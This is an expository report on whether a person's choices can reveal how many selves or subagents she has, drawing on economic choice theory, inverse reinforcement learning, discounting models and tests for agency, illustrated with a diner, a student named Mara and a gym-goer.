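Kalai and colleagues showed that *N* − 1 selves are always enough to explain a person's choices among *N* options. Any option that the person does not pick from the full menu can serve as the spare. Every other option gets a self that ranks it first and the spare second. If the person picks something other than the spare, the self that ranks it first explains the choice. If she picks the spare, at least one other option must be missing, because she does not pick the spare from the full menu. The self that ranks the missing option first then picks the spare.

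In the diner's case, chicken can be the spare. The recipe then produces one self that ranks steak first, chicken second and frog's legs last, and another that ranks frog's legs first, chicken second and steak last. This is the pair with the secret lover of frog's legs. The recipe would have produced selves to fit whatever he ordered, so this pair's fit with his choices is no evidence for it.

Few choice functions need fewer than the maximum of *N* − 1 orderings, where *N* is the number of options. Three options allow 24 choice functions, of which 6 fit a single ordering and 18 need two. Four options allow 20,736, of which only 24 fit a single ordering. Kalai and colleagues proved that as *N* grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than *N* − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero.

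Their proof supposes that *N* − 2 orderings are enough. We can always adjust the orderings so that no two have the same favourite, which leaves at least two options, *a* and *b*, that are nobody's favourite. Let *T* be the set of favourites of the selves that rank *a* above *b*. We can label the two options so that *T* has at most (*N* − 2)/2 members. The person can then never pick *a* from a menu that contains *b* and everything in *T*, because every self prefers either *b* or its own favourite to *a*. There are at least *M* = 2^((*N*−2)/2) such menus, and a choice function picked at random is very unlikely to avoid *a* on all of them. Allowing for the different ways to choose *a*, *b* and *T*, the share of choice functions that *N* − 2 orderings can explain is at most *N*² × 2^*N* × (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*. For 20 options, this is already less than 0.2 per cent.

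The result is about possible records, and people do not choose at random, so it would be remarkable if someone's choices among 20 options fitted two orderings. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggested looking for the smallest set of orderings, and treating the explanation as less meaningful the more orderings it needs. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) objects that this number does little to distinguish between choice functions when there are many options, since nearly all of them need the maximum. The number still separates the rare orderly records from the rest, but an interpreter may struggle to calculate it. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that finding the smallest set from an arbitrary collection of menus is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

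### When the smallest number misleads

Even an interpreter who finds the smallest set of orderings may miss the obvious explanation for a person's choices. Kalai and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's example of a guest at a college tea who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, and Daniel McFadden's remark that diners tend to order the second-cheapest wine. The guest presumably wants cake but doesn't want to look greedy, and the diner may think the cheapest wine is undrinkable.

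Kalai and colleagues proved that it takes log₂ *N* orderings, rounded up, to explain the choices of a person who always takes the second-best of *N* options. With 16 slices of cake, the guest would appear to have four selves, each of which takes the slice it likes best whenever it is in charge. None of these selves worries about looking greedy, so someone who knew only which slices the guest took would not discover that motive by counting orderings.

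The dinner choices can also be explained this way. Suppose that frog's legs are the most expensive dish and chicken the cheapest, and that the diner always orders the second most expensive dish available. He then takes chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, chicken over frog's legs, and steak from all three. These are the choices that seemed to need two selves, so the complete record does not even show that he has more than one.

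The count can be much further off when opposed motives both shape a single choice. Kalai and colleagues describe a voter who arranges the candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. For 100 candidates, their bounds imply that explaining his choices takes more than 40 orderings and at most 91. They thought a better explanation might be that he balances two opposed motives every time. Their method can't find this explanation because it assumes that one self makes each choice alone.

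An interpreter who goes only by a person's choices can also find one self where the person would describe two motives. For example, someone might always do the most moral thing available unless even that falls below some moral standard, in which case she does whatever suits her best. She might well say that her selfishness sometimes takes over from her conscience. But a single ordering of her options would produce the same choices. It puts the options above the standard first, ranked by how moral they are, and then the rest, ranked by how well they suit her. Her choices alone would therefore give the interpreter no reason to mention a second self.

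### Selves that decide together

The voter's case suggests letting all the selves contribute to every choice. An interpreter then needs an arbitration rule, a procedure that turns several subagents' goals into one action. Under the most obvious rule, each self scores every option and the person takes the option with the highest total. But the totals put the options in a single ordering, so this rule can't explain the dinner, however many selves there are. And if a person's choices do fit a single ordering, any number of selves could have scores whose totals produce it.

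The selves can explain the dinner only if their influence depends on the menu. Suppose one self gives chicken 3 points and the other dishes 0, while another gives steak 2, chicken 0 and frog's legs −10. The rule multiplies each self's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the menu, so that a self with more at stake counts for more, and then adds the results. With only steak and chicken on the menu, chicken gets 3 × 3 = 9 and steak gets 2 × 2 = 4. Adding frog's legs widens the second self's gap to 12, so steak gets 2 × 12 = 24, while chicken still gets 9. The same rule also matches the person's choices on the other two menus. Both selves now take part in every dinner, and the frog's legs matter because the second self finds them revolting.

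Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that a multi-self model usually has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even if the rule for combining the selves' preferences is fixed in advance. They counted how often a choice function violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and found that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. In the working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they showed that at most five selves ("reasons") are needed for each violation ("mistake"), given one further assumption about the rule and leaving aside exceptional cases.

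The number of selves has to come from something other than the person's choices. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number, which is easier to get for a committee, whose members an observer can count, than for a person. Some theorists assume a number instead. In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz treat a choice as a bargain among a person's selves, and use this to explain why people often prefer a compromise between extremes. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi note that this model has two selves. If the model fits people's choices well, that supports the theory as a whole, but the number of selves is still an assumption.

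### Fixing the procedure first

Other economists have responded by proposing a specific procedure that a person's choices could contradict. In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2005) proposed that people choose from a shortlist. A person first rules out every option that another available option beats on one criterion, then picks the best remaining option on a second, always using the same criteria in the same order. A cautious investor, for example, might first discard portfolios that are too risky and then choose the one with the highest expected return.

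A choice function comes from a shortlist of this kind if and only if it passes two tests. First, if a person picks an option from each of two menus, she must also pick it from the combined menu. Second, if she picks an option over a rival when only those two are available, and picks it again from a larger menu that includes both, she must never pick the rival from a menu that contains both and otherwise only options from the larger menu. The diner fails the first test because he picks chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs, but doesn't pick chicken when all three are available. Adding more rounds of elimination would not account for his choices. The theory therefore rules out some patterns of choice, while a theory with unlimited selves does not.

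It still allows behaviour that looks irrational. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which gray jays chose between raisins at different distances along a tube. All the birds preferred one raisin at 28 cm to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one at 28 cm to the three at 56 cm. A shortlist can explain these circular preferences, which no single ordering can.

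Suppose that Mara can study, use her phone or watch a film with her flatmate. When she has only two options, she picks the phone over studying, the film over the phone, and studying over the film. When she has all three, she studies. A shortlist would explain this if a considerate part of her first ruled out the phone whenever her flatmate had offered a film, and a second part then picked from what was left. The second part prefers the phone to studying and studying to the film, so when the phone is ruled out, it picks studying.

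Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, worked out how much of this an interpreter can recover. If adding an option makes a person switch from her earlier pick to something other than the new option, the new option must have eliminated her earlier pick in the first round. Adding the film makes Mara switch from the phone to studying, so her first part must rank the film above the phone. If a person picks one option over another from a small menu but makes the opposite choice from a larger one, the original preference must belong to the second round. Mara picks the phone over studying when those are her only options, but picks studying when she could also see the film, so her second part must rank the phone above studying.

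Mara's choices do not show which part prefers studying to the film, because she would choose the same thing from every menu whichever part it was. The interpreter could settle the question by assuming that each part's preferences are transitive, so that a part that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The considerate part ranks the film above the phone. If it also ranked studying above the film, it would have to rank studying above the phone, and it would rule out the phone whenever Mara could study. But Mara does pick the phone over studying, so the preference for studying over the film must belong to the second part. The interpreter reaches this answer by assuming more about the parts, without learning anything more about Mara.

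Dutta and Horan's results are least informative about consistent people. If a person's choices fit a single ordering, an interpreter can divide the comparisons between two rounds in any way. With three options, there are three comparisons and eight ways to divide them, including two that put all three in the same round. Mara's brother therefore could not prove that she is only one agent by showing that her choices were perfectly consistent.

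Recovering the two criteria also doesn't show which of them expresses what the person wants. Dutta and Horan describe cases where the first criterion can be her real preference and the second only breaks ties, and others where the first only limits what she considers and the second is her real preference among the remaining options. They recommend caution about inferring more than behaviour directly reveals, and take no position on what would justify treating one criterion as the true preference.

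### The same choices under different procedures

The number of selves also depends on which procedure the interpreter assumes. In an example from Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, a person picks her favourite of three options. Adding a fourth option eliminates that favourite, so she picks her second choice. Adding a fifth eliminates her second choice as well, so she picks her third. A shortlist procedure explains these choices with two criteria.

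Suppose instead that one self decides each menu alone and always takes its own favourite. A self that picks the third option from all five likes it best, so it would also have picked it from the smaller menus. The same reasoning applies to the person's pick from the menu of four, so a different self must decide each of the three menus. An interpreter who believes in shortlists would find two parts in this person, and one who believes that selves take turns would find at least three, even though they would agree about everything she chooses.

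Sometimes we can't tell which procedure a person used, even from a complete record of her choices. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) compared two theories in which a person chooses by repeatedly eliminating options. In the first, she applies a series of criteria, each of which can compare the options in any way that doesn't form a cycle. In the second, she scores the options on one dimension after another and eliminates an option only if another scores higher by more than a fixed amount, as a house buyer might ignore a small difference in price. With a finite number of options, the two theories allow exactly the same choice functions, although the second looks much more restrictive.

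The most complete recovery of a person's parts comes from data on how often she picks each option. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, combine a deliberate system, which always takes the best option, with an automatic one, which picks options at random in proportion to their attractiveness. If the deliberate system is in control with probability α, the probability of choosing option *x* from menu *S* is

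The probability of choosing *x* from *S* is (1 − α) × *w*(*x*) / (total of *w* over *S*), plus α if *x* is the best option in *S*.

Here *w* stands for attractiveness. Suppose that Mara's deliberate system prefers studying to her phone, and that she studies on 70 per cent of evenings. Her deliberate system might be in control 40 per cent of the time, with both options equally attractive to her automatic system (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Or it might be in control 60 per cent of the time, with the phone three times as attractive as studying to her automatic system (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7). The 70 per cent figure alone can't show which is right. But Masatlioglu and Vu proved that choice frequencies from all menus of two and three options determine α (the share of the time the deliberate system is in control), the deliberate ranking and the relative attractiveness of every option.

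This is about as much as choices could show, but it is unique only within the formula. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes a person who remembers her past experiences with probability α and otherwise guesses, a person who follows an expert's recommendation with probability α, and a person with two selves, one of which likes variety. The data would give the same numbers in every case. In the first two, the numbers would measure her memory or her trust in the expert, and she need not have a second self.

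A similar limit applies to *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021), which models a person who looks for reasons to justify what she has already done. An observer can identify what she wants from her later choices, along with the justifications available to her that ever affect what she does. As with the diner's taste for frog's legs, no one could tell from her behaviour whether she had any others.

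### What a complete record leaves undecided

Choices can therefore refute a theory of someone's selves if the theory says in advance how the selves decide or how many there are. They can show that she is not a single agent who always takes her favourite from a fixed ordering. If we assume a suitable procedure, we can also use her choices to work out which part has which preferences, but her choices cannot establish which procedure she uses. *Bounded Rationality in Choice Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2024) surveys five main ways economists have modelled departures from rational choice, so an interpreter has several models to choose from.

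Two interpreters of the diner can agree about every meal he would order from these three dishes and still disagree about how many selves he has. This disagreement goes deeper than the one between Dennett's Jones and Brown, who expected different things of Ella. On the pattern view, both interpreters may have found something real. But a strong realist need not give up, because these results concern only what someone can learn from choices. If the diner always orders the second most expensive dish, he must be keeping track of prices, and covering them on the menu might change what he orders. A man with one self that loves steak and another that loves chicken would have no reason to care about prices.

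## Does preferring the simplest explanation single out one split?

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Kalai and colleagues followed it when they looked for the smallest set of orderings, and so does anyone who compares the description lengths of Mara's evenings. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that the rule fails even when a person has a single set of goals and the interpreter already knows what she would do in every situation.

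### Goals and planners

Their paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what someone wants from what she does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how good the action is by the person's own standards. A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's biases, forgetfulness and bad habits, so the interpreter has to infer both the planner and the reward function from a single policy.

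A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a person when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's policy. Suppose an interpreter claims that all Mara wants is to own as many umbrellas as possible. That goal fits her behaviour exactly when paired with a planner that produces her policy whatever reward function it receives. Her behaviour therefore puts no limit on what she might want until the interpreter assumes something about how she plans.

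An AI that tried to help Mara without such an assumption could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the gap between the reward someone gets and the most she could have got. Whatever the AI does, under some reward function this gap is at least half the largest gap that any policy could cause under any reward function. Since every reward function fits Mara's behaviour, the AI can't rule that one out.

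### Three short explanations

The umbrella story seems contrived, but preferring the simplest explanation may not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They built three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy and are hardly more complex than the policy itself. Suppose Mara's policy is to use her phone if it is in sight and to study otherwise.

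| Planner | What Mara wants | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action is worth 0 | She follows the rule whatever she wants |
| Greedy | To follow the rule: 1 for the action it prescribes, 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To break the rule: −1 for the action it prescribes, 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

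A program for the greedy pair needs only the rule, an instruction to award 1 for following it, and a loop that finds the best action. No other fitting pair can have a much shorter program, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. But none of the three pairs would help anyone advise Mara, because she never makes a mistake in the first two and everything she does is a mistake in the third.

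Any explanation can also be reversed by negating both the planner and the reward function. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −*p* does with −*R* what *p* does with *R*. Mara's brother thinks she wants to pass the exam and works towards what she wants, except that she picks up her phone whenever she sees it. The reverse of his account is that she wants to fail and works against what she wants, with the same exception for the phone. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation she could face, and the second is longer by little more than two minus signs.

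A reversed goal can sometimes explain the same behavior even with a sensible planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house, Bob is playing very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he is ahead. Looking inside Alice might show which goal she has, if we knew what her internal symbols stood for.

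### What is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs always fit. Their claims about length depend on the programming language. They call a language reasonable if converting a fitting pair into a degenerate one, or into its own reverse, adds at most a small number of bits, *c*. They proved that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the shortest fitting pair, and every pair is within *c* bits of its reverse. Whether a real language is reasonable is a matter of judgment, but the conversions require only loops, comparisons and minus signs.

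Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation of a person is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to state how strongly each bias affects each decision, and the degenerate ones leave this out. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from errors.

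This part of the case is much weaker. Mara's policy is very long, so a sensible explanation of her may also be very long and still be the shortest way to produce it. If her behaviour comes from something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program for it might contain them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to include that program and add a wrapper. Physicists could similarly replace any theory with a law that whatever the theory predicts will happen, and they do not give up on simplicity because of that. Nobody knows whether the shortest program for a human being contains a planner and goals. But even if it does, reversing both would produce an explanation of almost the same length.

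### From one agent to several parts

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person with one reward function. The extension to subagents here is this report's own, not a published result. It replaces the reward function with a list, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, one for each part, and the planner with an arbitration rule *A*. A split fits Mara if *A*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) = π.

If there is no limit on the arbitration rule, any list of goals can be paired with a rule that produces Mara's actual behaviour, because the rule doesn't have to depend on the goals. Mara could have a planner and a thrill-seeker, or seven parts that each want an umbrella of a different colour. The diner needed enough selves with suitable tastes only because the rule there had to give at least one self its favourite dish at each meal.

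Preferring short descriptions eliminates the seven umbrella-lovers, whose goals take bits to state and explain nothing, but not parts whose goals merely copy the behaviour. One part could want whatever Mara does when her phone is in sight, and another whatever she does when it isn't, with each in charge on its own evenings. This split takes hardly longer to state than the rule about the phone, and it differs from the flatmate's split only if the flatmate's planner and thrill-seeker have goals that extend beyond these evenings.

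An interpreter can also reverse just one part's goals. Suppose the planner scores studying 5 and the phone 0, while the thrill-seeker scores the phone 8 and studying 0. The arbitration rule adds the scores, but halves the thrill-seeker's when the phone is out of sight. The phone wins by 8 to 5 when Mara can see it, and studying wins by 5 to 4 when she can't. If the interpreter replaces the thrill-seeker with a part that loathes the phone and scores it −8, and the rule subtracts this part's scores instead of adding them, every total stays the same.

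In general, if *A*′ reverses the scores of part *i* and then applies *A*, it produces the same policy from −*R*ᵢ as *A* does from *R*ᵢ. With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which goals to reverse, and stating the choice takes only *n* bits. So even someone who knew that Mara had two parts, and knew the size of every score, would have four descriptions of almost equal length, including one in which both parts have the opposite of the goals the flatmate attributes to them.

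Interpreters sometimes ascribe goals that the behaviour works against, which weakens what seems a fair reason to dismiss the phone-hating part. From the intentional stance, the observer ascribes whatever desires make the behaviour sensible, so it is almost true by definition that a part which always brings about the opposite of what it wants does not really want it. But an IFS therapist assumes that a part which drives someone to drink is trying to protect her and goes about it badly. A harsher observer might think the part wants to hurt her and does so effectively. Both can explain the drinking, because the therapist assumes the part has a kinder goal but plans worse.

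### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a description depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language a single symbol could stand for the sensible explanation. For any two languages, the difference in length has a fixed limit, but for some pairs that limit is very large. An interpreter might therefore choose a language that, like English, has short words for hunger, boredom, habit and temptation, so that ordinary explanations of people come out short. That choice would build in much of what the interpreter believes about people, and someone who doubted those beliefs could choose another language. Even in English, reversing a goal takes only the short word "not".

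Another possibility is to count a program's running time as well as its length. This seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to run Mara's rule once for every available action to find the one that earns the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann answered that a planner with access to the reward function's code could extract the rule and run it only once. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. An interpreter could get round that requirement by describing a person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

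### Many people and much background knowledge

Real interpreters know more than one person. Suppose 50 people share a planner that takes 1,000 bits to state, and each person's goals take another 100, for a total of 6,000 bits. The indifferent planner no longer works, since it would make all 50 people behave identically. The greedy planner still fits, but each person's reward function has to reproduce that person's behaviour. If the interpreter must write a separate program for each person's goals, every program has to include the shared planner, and the total rises to about 55,000 bits.

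So knowing many people can help, but only with a rule about how to write the description. If a single program may describe everyone's goals, it can state the shared planner once and then reward each person for doing what that planner would do, which takes only slightly more than 6,000 bits. Whether or not this is allowed, 50 people who all want the opposite and all plan backwards are nearly as simple to describe as 50 who do neither. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Shah and colleagues (2019) also ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn how people plan and what they want in two separate steps.

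An interpreter can also ask Mara what she wants. If she says she wishes she had studied, most people would count that as good evidence. But what she says is part of her policy, so a greedy planner paired with a reward for saying it explains the remark too. To treat the remark as testimony, the interpreter has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that self-reports alone could settle the matter, because people's judgments of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

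### Why people agree about each other's goals

Despite this problem, people often reach similar conclusions about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they must therefore share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. One example would be the assumption that people who cry out after touching a stove did not want to burn themselves. Such an assumption is normative because it sets a standard by which some behaviour counts as a mistake, but it need not be moral. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

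They do not measure how much people agree, and most of the studies they cite are about disagreement. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds.

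Even where people agree, a strong realist can accept that they rely on shared assumptions and still hold that those assumptions are true. People have similar minds, so someone who uses her own mind as a model for another person's may often be right, even if behaviour cannot prove her assumptions. The result therefore refutes the view that behaviour and simplicity are enough to establish what Mara wants, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about what she wants.

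The agreement also covers less than a realist about parts needs. Mara's brother, flatmate and doctor would all say that she wants to pass her exam, but they disagree about how many parts she has. Plato, Freud and Schwartz also disagree about how many parts a person has. Shared assumptions may be enough to identify one of her goals but not a split.

### What stays open when the planner is known

Most research in this field avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner. Even then, behaviour often narrows the reward function only to a set of candidates, which researchers call partial identifiability. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished a harmless kind of ambiguity from one that matters. Nobody can tell from behaviour whether a person's rewards are in dollars or cents, but the difference has no effect on what she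 would do in any environment. The ambiguity matters when her behaviour fits two goals that would lead her to act differently in another environment. An observer who can design the environments needs only a few to remove this second kind of ambiguity, provided the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain however many environments the observer uses, because it arises from not knowing how well the person plans.

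One common ambiguity resembles a refundable deposit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, in which *h* is any function that assigns a number to each situation and β is the weight a person gives to the next step compared with this one:

new reward = old reward + β × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h* of the present situation

Mara might gain 10 points of pleasure when she opens her textbook and lose 10 when she closes it, or she might feel nothing either time. If we ignore discounting, she would make the same choices in both cases. An interpreter who can watch her in two environments that respond differently enough to her actions can work out how many points she gets from each action, except for a constant added to all of them. But the proof still assumes that the interpreter knows how she plans.

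In practice, nobody knows exactly how a person plans. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human planning will ever be free of error. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of planning led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

### A present self and a later self

Some familiar inner conflicts are between a person at two different times, as when someone sets an early alarm and then switches it off. Economists trace such reversals to how people discount the future. Under exponential discounting, each extra unit of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so the passage of time alone never changes a person's preferences between plans. Human behaviour fits hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward after a delay of *t* has weight 1/(1 + *kt*), which falls steeply at first and more gently later.

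*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, the benefits that follow are worth 30, and going home is worth 0. With *k* = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. But once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute person keeps to her first plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it.

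Skalse and Abate analysed naïve and sophisticated people who also make random errors, and worked out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour. They proved that in nearly every environment of the kind they studied, a person's behaviour is not enough to determine what that person should do under a different form of discounting.

A variation on the gym example shows what their result means for subagents. Suppose an interpreter knows that a woman is naïve and discounts hyperbolically, and sees her buy a membership and go home. The original rewards explain this, but so does a different set in which she gains 1 point from buying, loses 1 from exercising and gets nothing from the benefits. Under both sets, buying beats going home by 1 point at the start, and going home beats exercising by 1 point afterwards, so even her random errors would follow the same pattern. Under the original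 rewards, her earlier self wants her to exercise and her later self refuses, but under the new ones her two selves never disagree, because she enjoys buying memberships and dislikes exercise.

The two cases call for different help. If she followed advice to give the future its full weight, she would exercise in the first case, for a total of 13 points, and go home in the second. An interpreter could tell the cases apart by arranging for the benefits to arrive at the same time as the exercise, which would change what she does only in the first case. But watching her at the original gym, for however long, would not show whether she has two selves in conflict.

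### Recent work on imperfect agents and new situations

Researchers have recently tried to do without the assumption that the person they observe already acts well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who starts out acting badly and improves with practice. They prove that an observer can learn her preferences in some versions of this problem, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with several imperfect people at once. A reward function that gives every action the same value fits them all, so the method adds constraints to exclude it. The method then chooses among the remaining candidates by comparison with a policy "known, or assumed" to be much worse. Someone has to judge that policy to be worse, and that judgment is a normative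 assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said would be necessary.

The problem is harder with several agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) cites a finding by Freihaut and Ramponi that the reward functions compatible with players' behaviour in a game are sometimes not enough to tell whether the players are cooperating or competing. An observer of a game can at least see who the players are and what each of them does. Mara's parts, if she has any, all act through one body, so it would presumably be even harder to tell whether her thrill-seeker opposes the planner or gives it a useful rest.

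An agent can also be hard to predict when we are unsure what it believes, even if its goal is clear. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works for its usual patients. They ask which it would choose for patients after another drug has altered their blood pressure. The AI might have learned a model of the world in which the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent, or one in which the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. Both models fit everything the AI has seen and done, so an observer cannot predict its choice.

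Observers can do better if they know what the agent wants and can watch it under many different changes to its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that cope almost perfectly with every change in a suitable range. For almost all environments that meet certain conditions, an observer can use such an agent's choices to build an approximate model of how the parts of the environment that matter to its goal affect one another. An interpreter of Mara is still trying to find out her goals and cannot watch her under many such changes. Mara also loses 60 evenings to her phone, so she does not cope almost perfectly with every change in her surroundings.

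## When is a part of a person an agent in its own right?

Mara's flatmate thinks that the sight of the phone brings out a thrill-seeking part of Mara, but a mere habit would fit the record just as well. Anyone who calls this part a subagent is making two claims that need different evidence: that something in Mara chooses actions for their results, and that this something is not just Mara.

### Habits, moods, modules and goals

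A habit is a learned link between a cue and a response. Mara, for example, reaches for the phone when she sees it, whether or not there is anything worth checking. A mood affects how everything seems for a while without aiming at anything, as when tiredness makes every task look longer. A module is a mechanism that does one job, such as recognising a friend's face, whatever else the person is doing. An agent acts to get a result, so it tries another method when its usual one stops working.

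We can test this by blocking the usual method and seeing what happens. Mara's record already contains a weak version of this test. The phone was out of sight on 140 evenings, and she studied on 130 of them. That fits a habit better than a part that goes looking for amusement, although she fetched the phone on the other ten evenings. The flatmate can reply that the thrill-seeker becomes active only once Mara has seen the phone. To test that, the flatmate could wait until Mara has come home and seen the phone, then hide it while she makes tea. If she has only a habit, she may feel for the phone on the empty shelf and then open her textbook. If a part of her wants amusement, she will find the laptop, or turn on the television if the laptop's battery is flat.

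What Mara does instead is also a clue to what she wanted. Watching videos on the laptop would support the flatmate's explanation, while lying down on the sofa would support the doctor's. If she rang a friend, both explanations might be wrong.

### What the substitution test can't show

A habit can pass this test by luck. Mara may have a second habit of opening the laptop whenever she sits down with tea, so the flatmate should look for a method that Mara has never used, such as borrowing a neighbour's tablet. A goal-directed part can also fail the test if it doesn't know where the laptop is or doesn't think a video is worth the trouble. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about poker in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. The best player at the table can lose through bad luck, so one game is a poor guide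 to her ability.

Persistence is weaker evidence than a change of method. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a language model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which falls down once it reaches a certain height. The model can then give up or start again, and starting again is a natural sign of a goal. Another test counts how many measurements a model takes before it submits an estimate of a height, when each one helps less than the last. But language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could mean that the model is stuck or that it is being careful. The same doubt would arise if Mara checked the empty shelf five times.

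The test also has to exclude goals that just copy Mara's behaviour, since a part with such a goal could never fail. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical measure that can exclude them by considering only goals about the state of the world, not the system's own actions. "Being amused by nine o'clock" would qualify, because Mara could achieve it in several ways or fail to achieve it.

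Even a clear pass leaves the second claim open. Suppose Mara borrows the tablet for the first time. Something in her wanted amusement and worked out how to get it, but that something may have been Mara as a whole. A single agent who at seven wants to pass an exam and at eight wants to be amused would use all her ingenuity for each purpose in turn. Catching Mara working against herself, for instance by blocking websites in the morning and getting round the block at night, wouldn't settle the matter either. The sophisticated gym-goer who never buys a membership also plans around her later choices, and economists describe her as one person.

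### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gave a more general reason to expect parts. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, began by wondering what the world's financial markets maximise, as he explains in a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*. No trader makes a deal that leaves her worse off by her own standards, so nobody can repeatedly take a little money from a market by leading it through a cycle of trades. Yet he argued that a market need not behave like a single trader with one set of goals.

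If someone pays £10 to swap a first job for a second, £10 to swap the second for a third and £10 to swap the third for the first, she has her original job and is £30 poorer. Economists often conclude that people who never make such a cycle of swaps must be maximising a single utility function, which gives every option a score. Wentworth noticed that this doesn't follow if preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the person has no preference and keeps whichever she already has.

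A committee behaves like this if each member ranks all the options and any member can veto a swap. It accepts only swaps that every member wants, so it never returns to an option it has given up, and it keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. Conversely, we can represent any person with a finite set of preferences that contains no cycles as such a committee. For each pair of options that she won't swap in either direction, we add two members who share all her definite preferences, one who ranks the first option higher and one who ranks the second higher. The committee then accepts exactly the swaps that she does.

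But there is usually more than one such committee. Suppose a woman could work in teaching, nursing or law, and never swaps one of these jobs for another. A committee of two can match her only if its members disagree about every pair of jobs, so one member's ranking must be the reverse of the other's. The six possible rankings of three jobs form three pairs of opposites, so three different committees of two could match her.

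| One member's ranking | The other member's ranking | Job that both put in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| teaching, nursing, law | law, nursing, teaching | nursing |
| teaching, law, nursing | nursing, law, teaching | law |
| nursing, teaching, law | law, teaching, nursing | teaching |

The difference between the committees would matter to a careers adviser who wanted to spare both parts their least favourite job. The adviser would recommend nursing, law or teaching depending on the committee, and the woman's behaviour doesn't show which is right. With five jobs, 60 committees of two would fit her behaviour. Larger committees can also fit it. For example, of the 20 ways to choose three different rankings of three jobs, 14 give a committee that never agrees to a swap.

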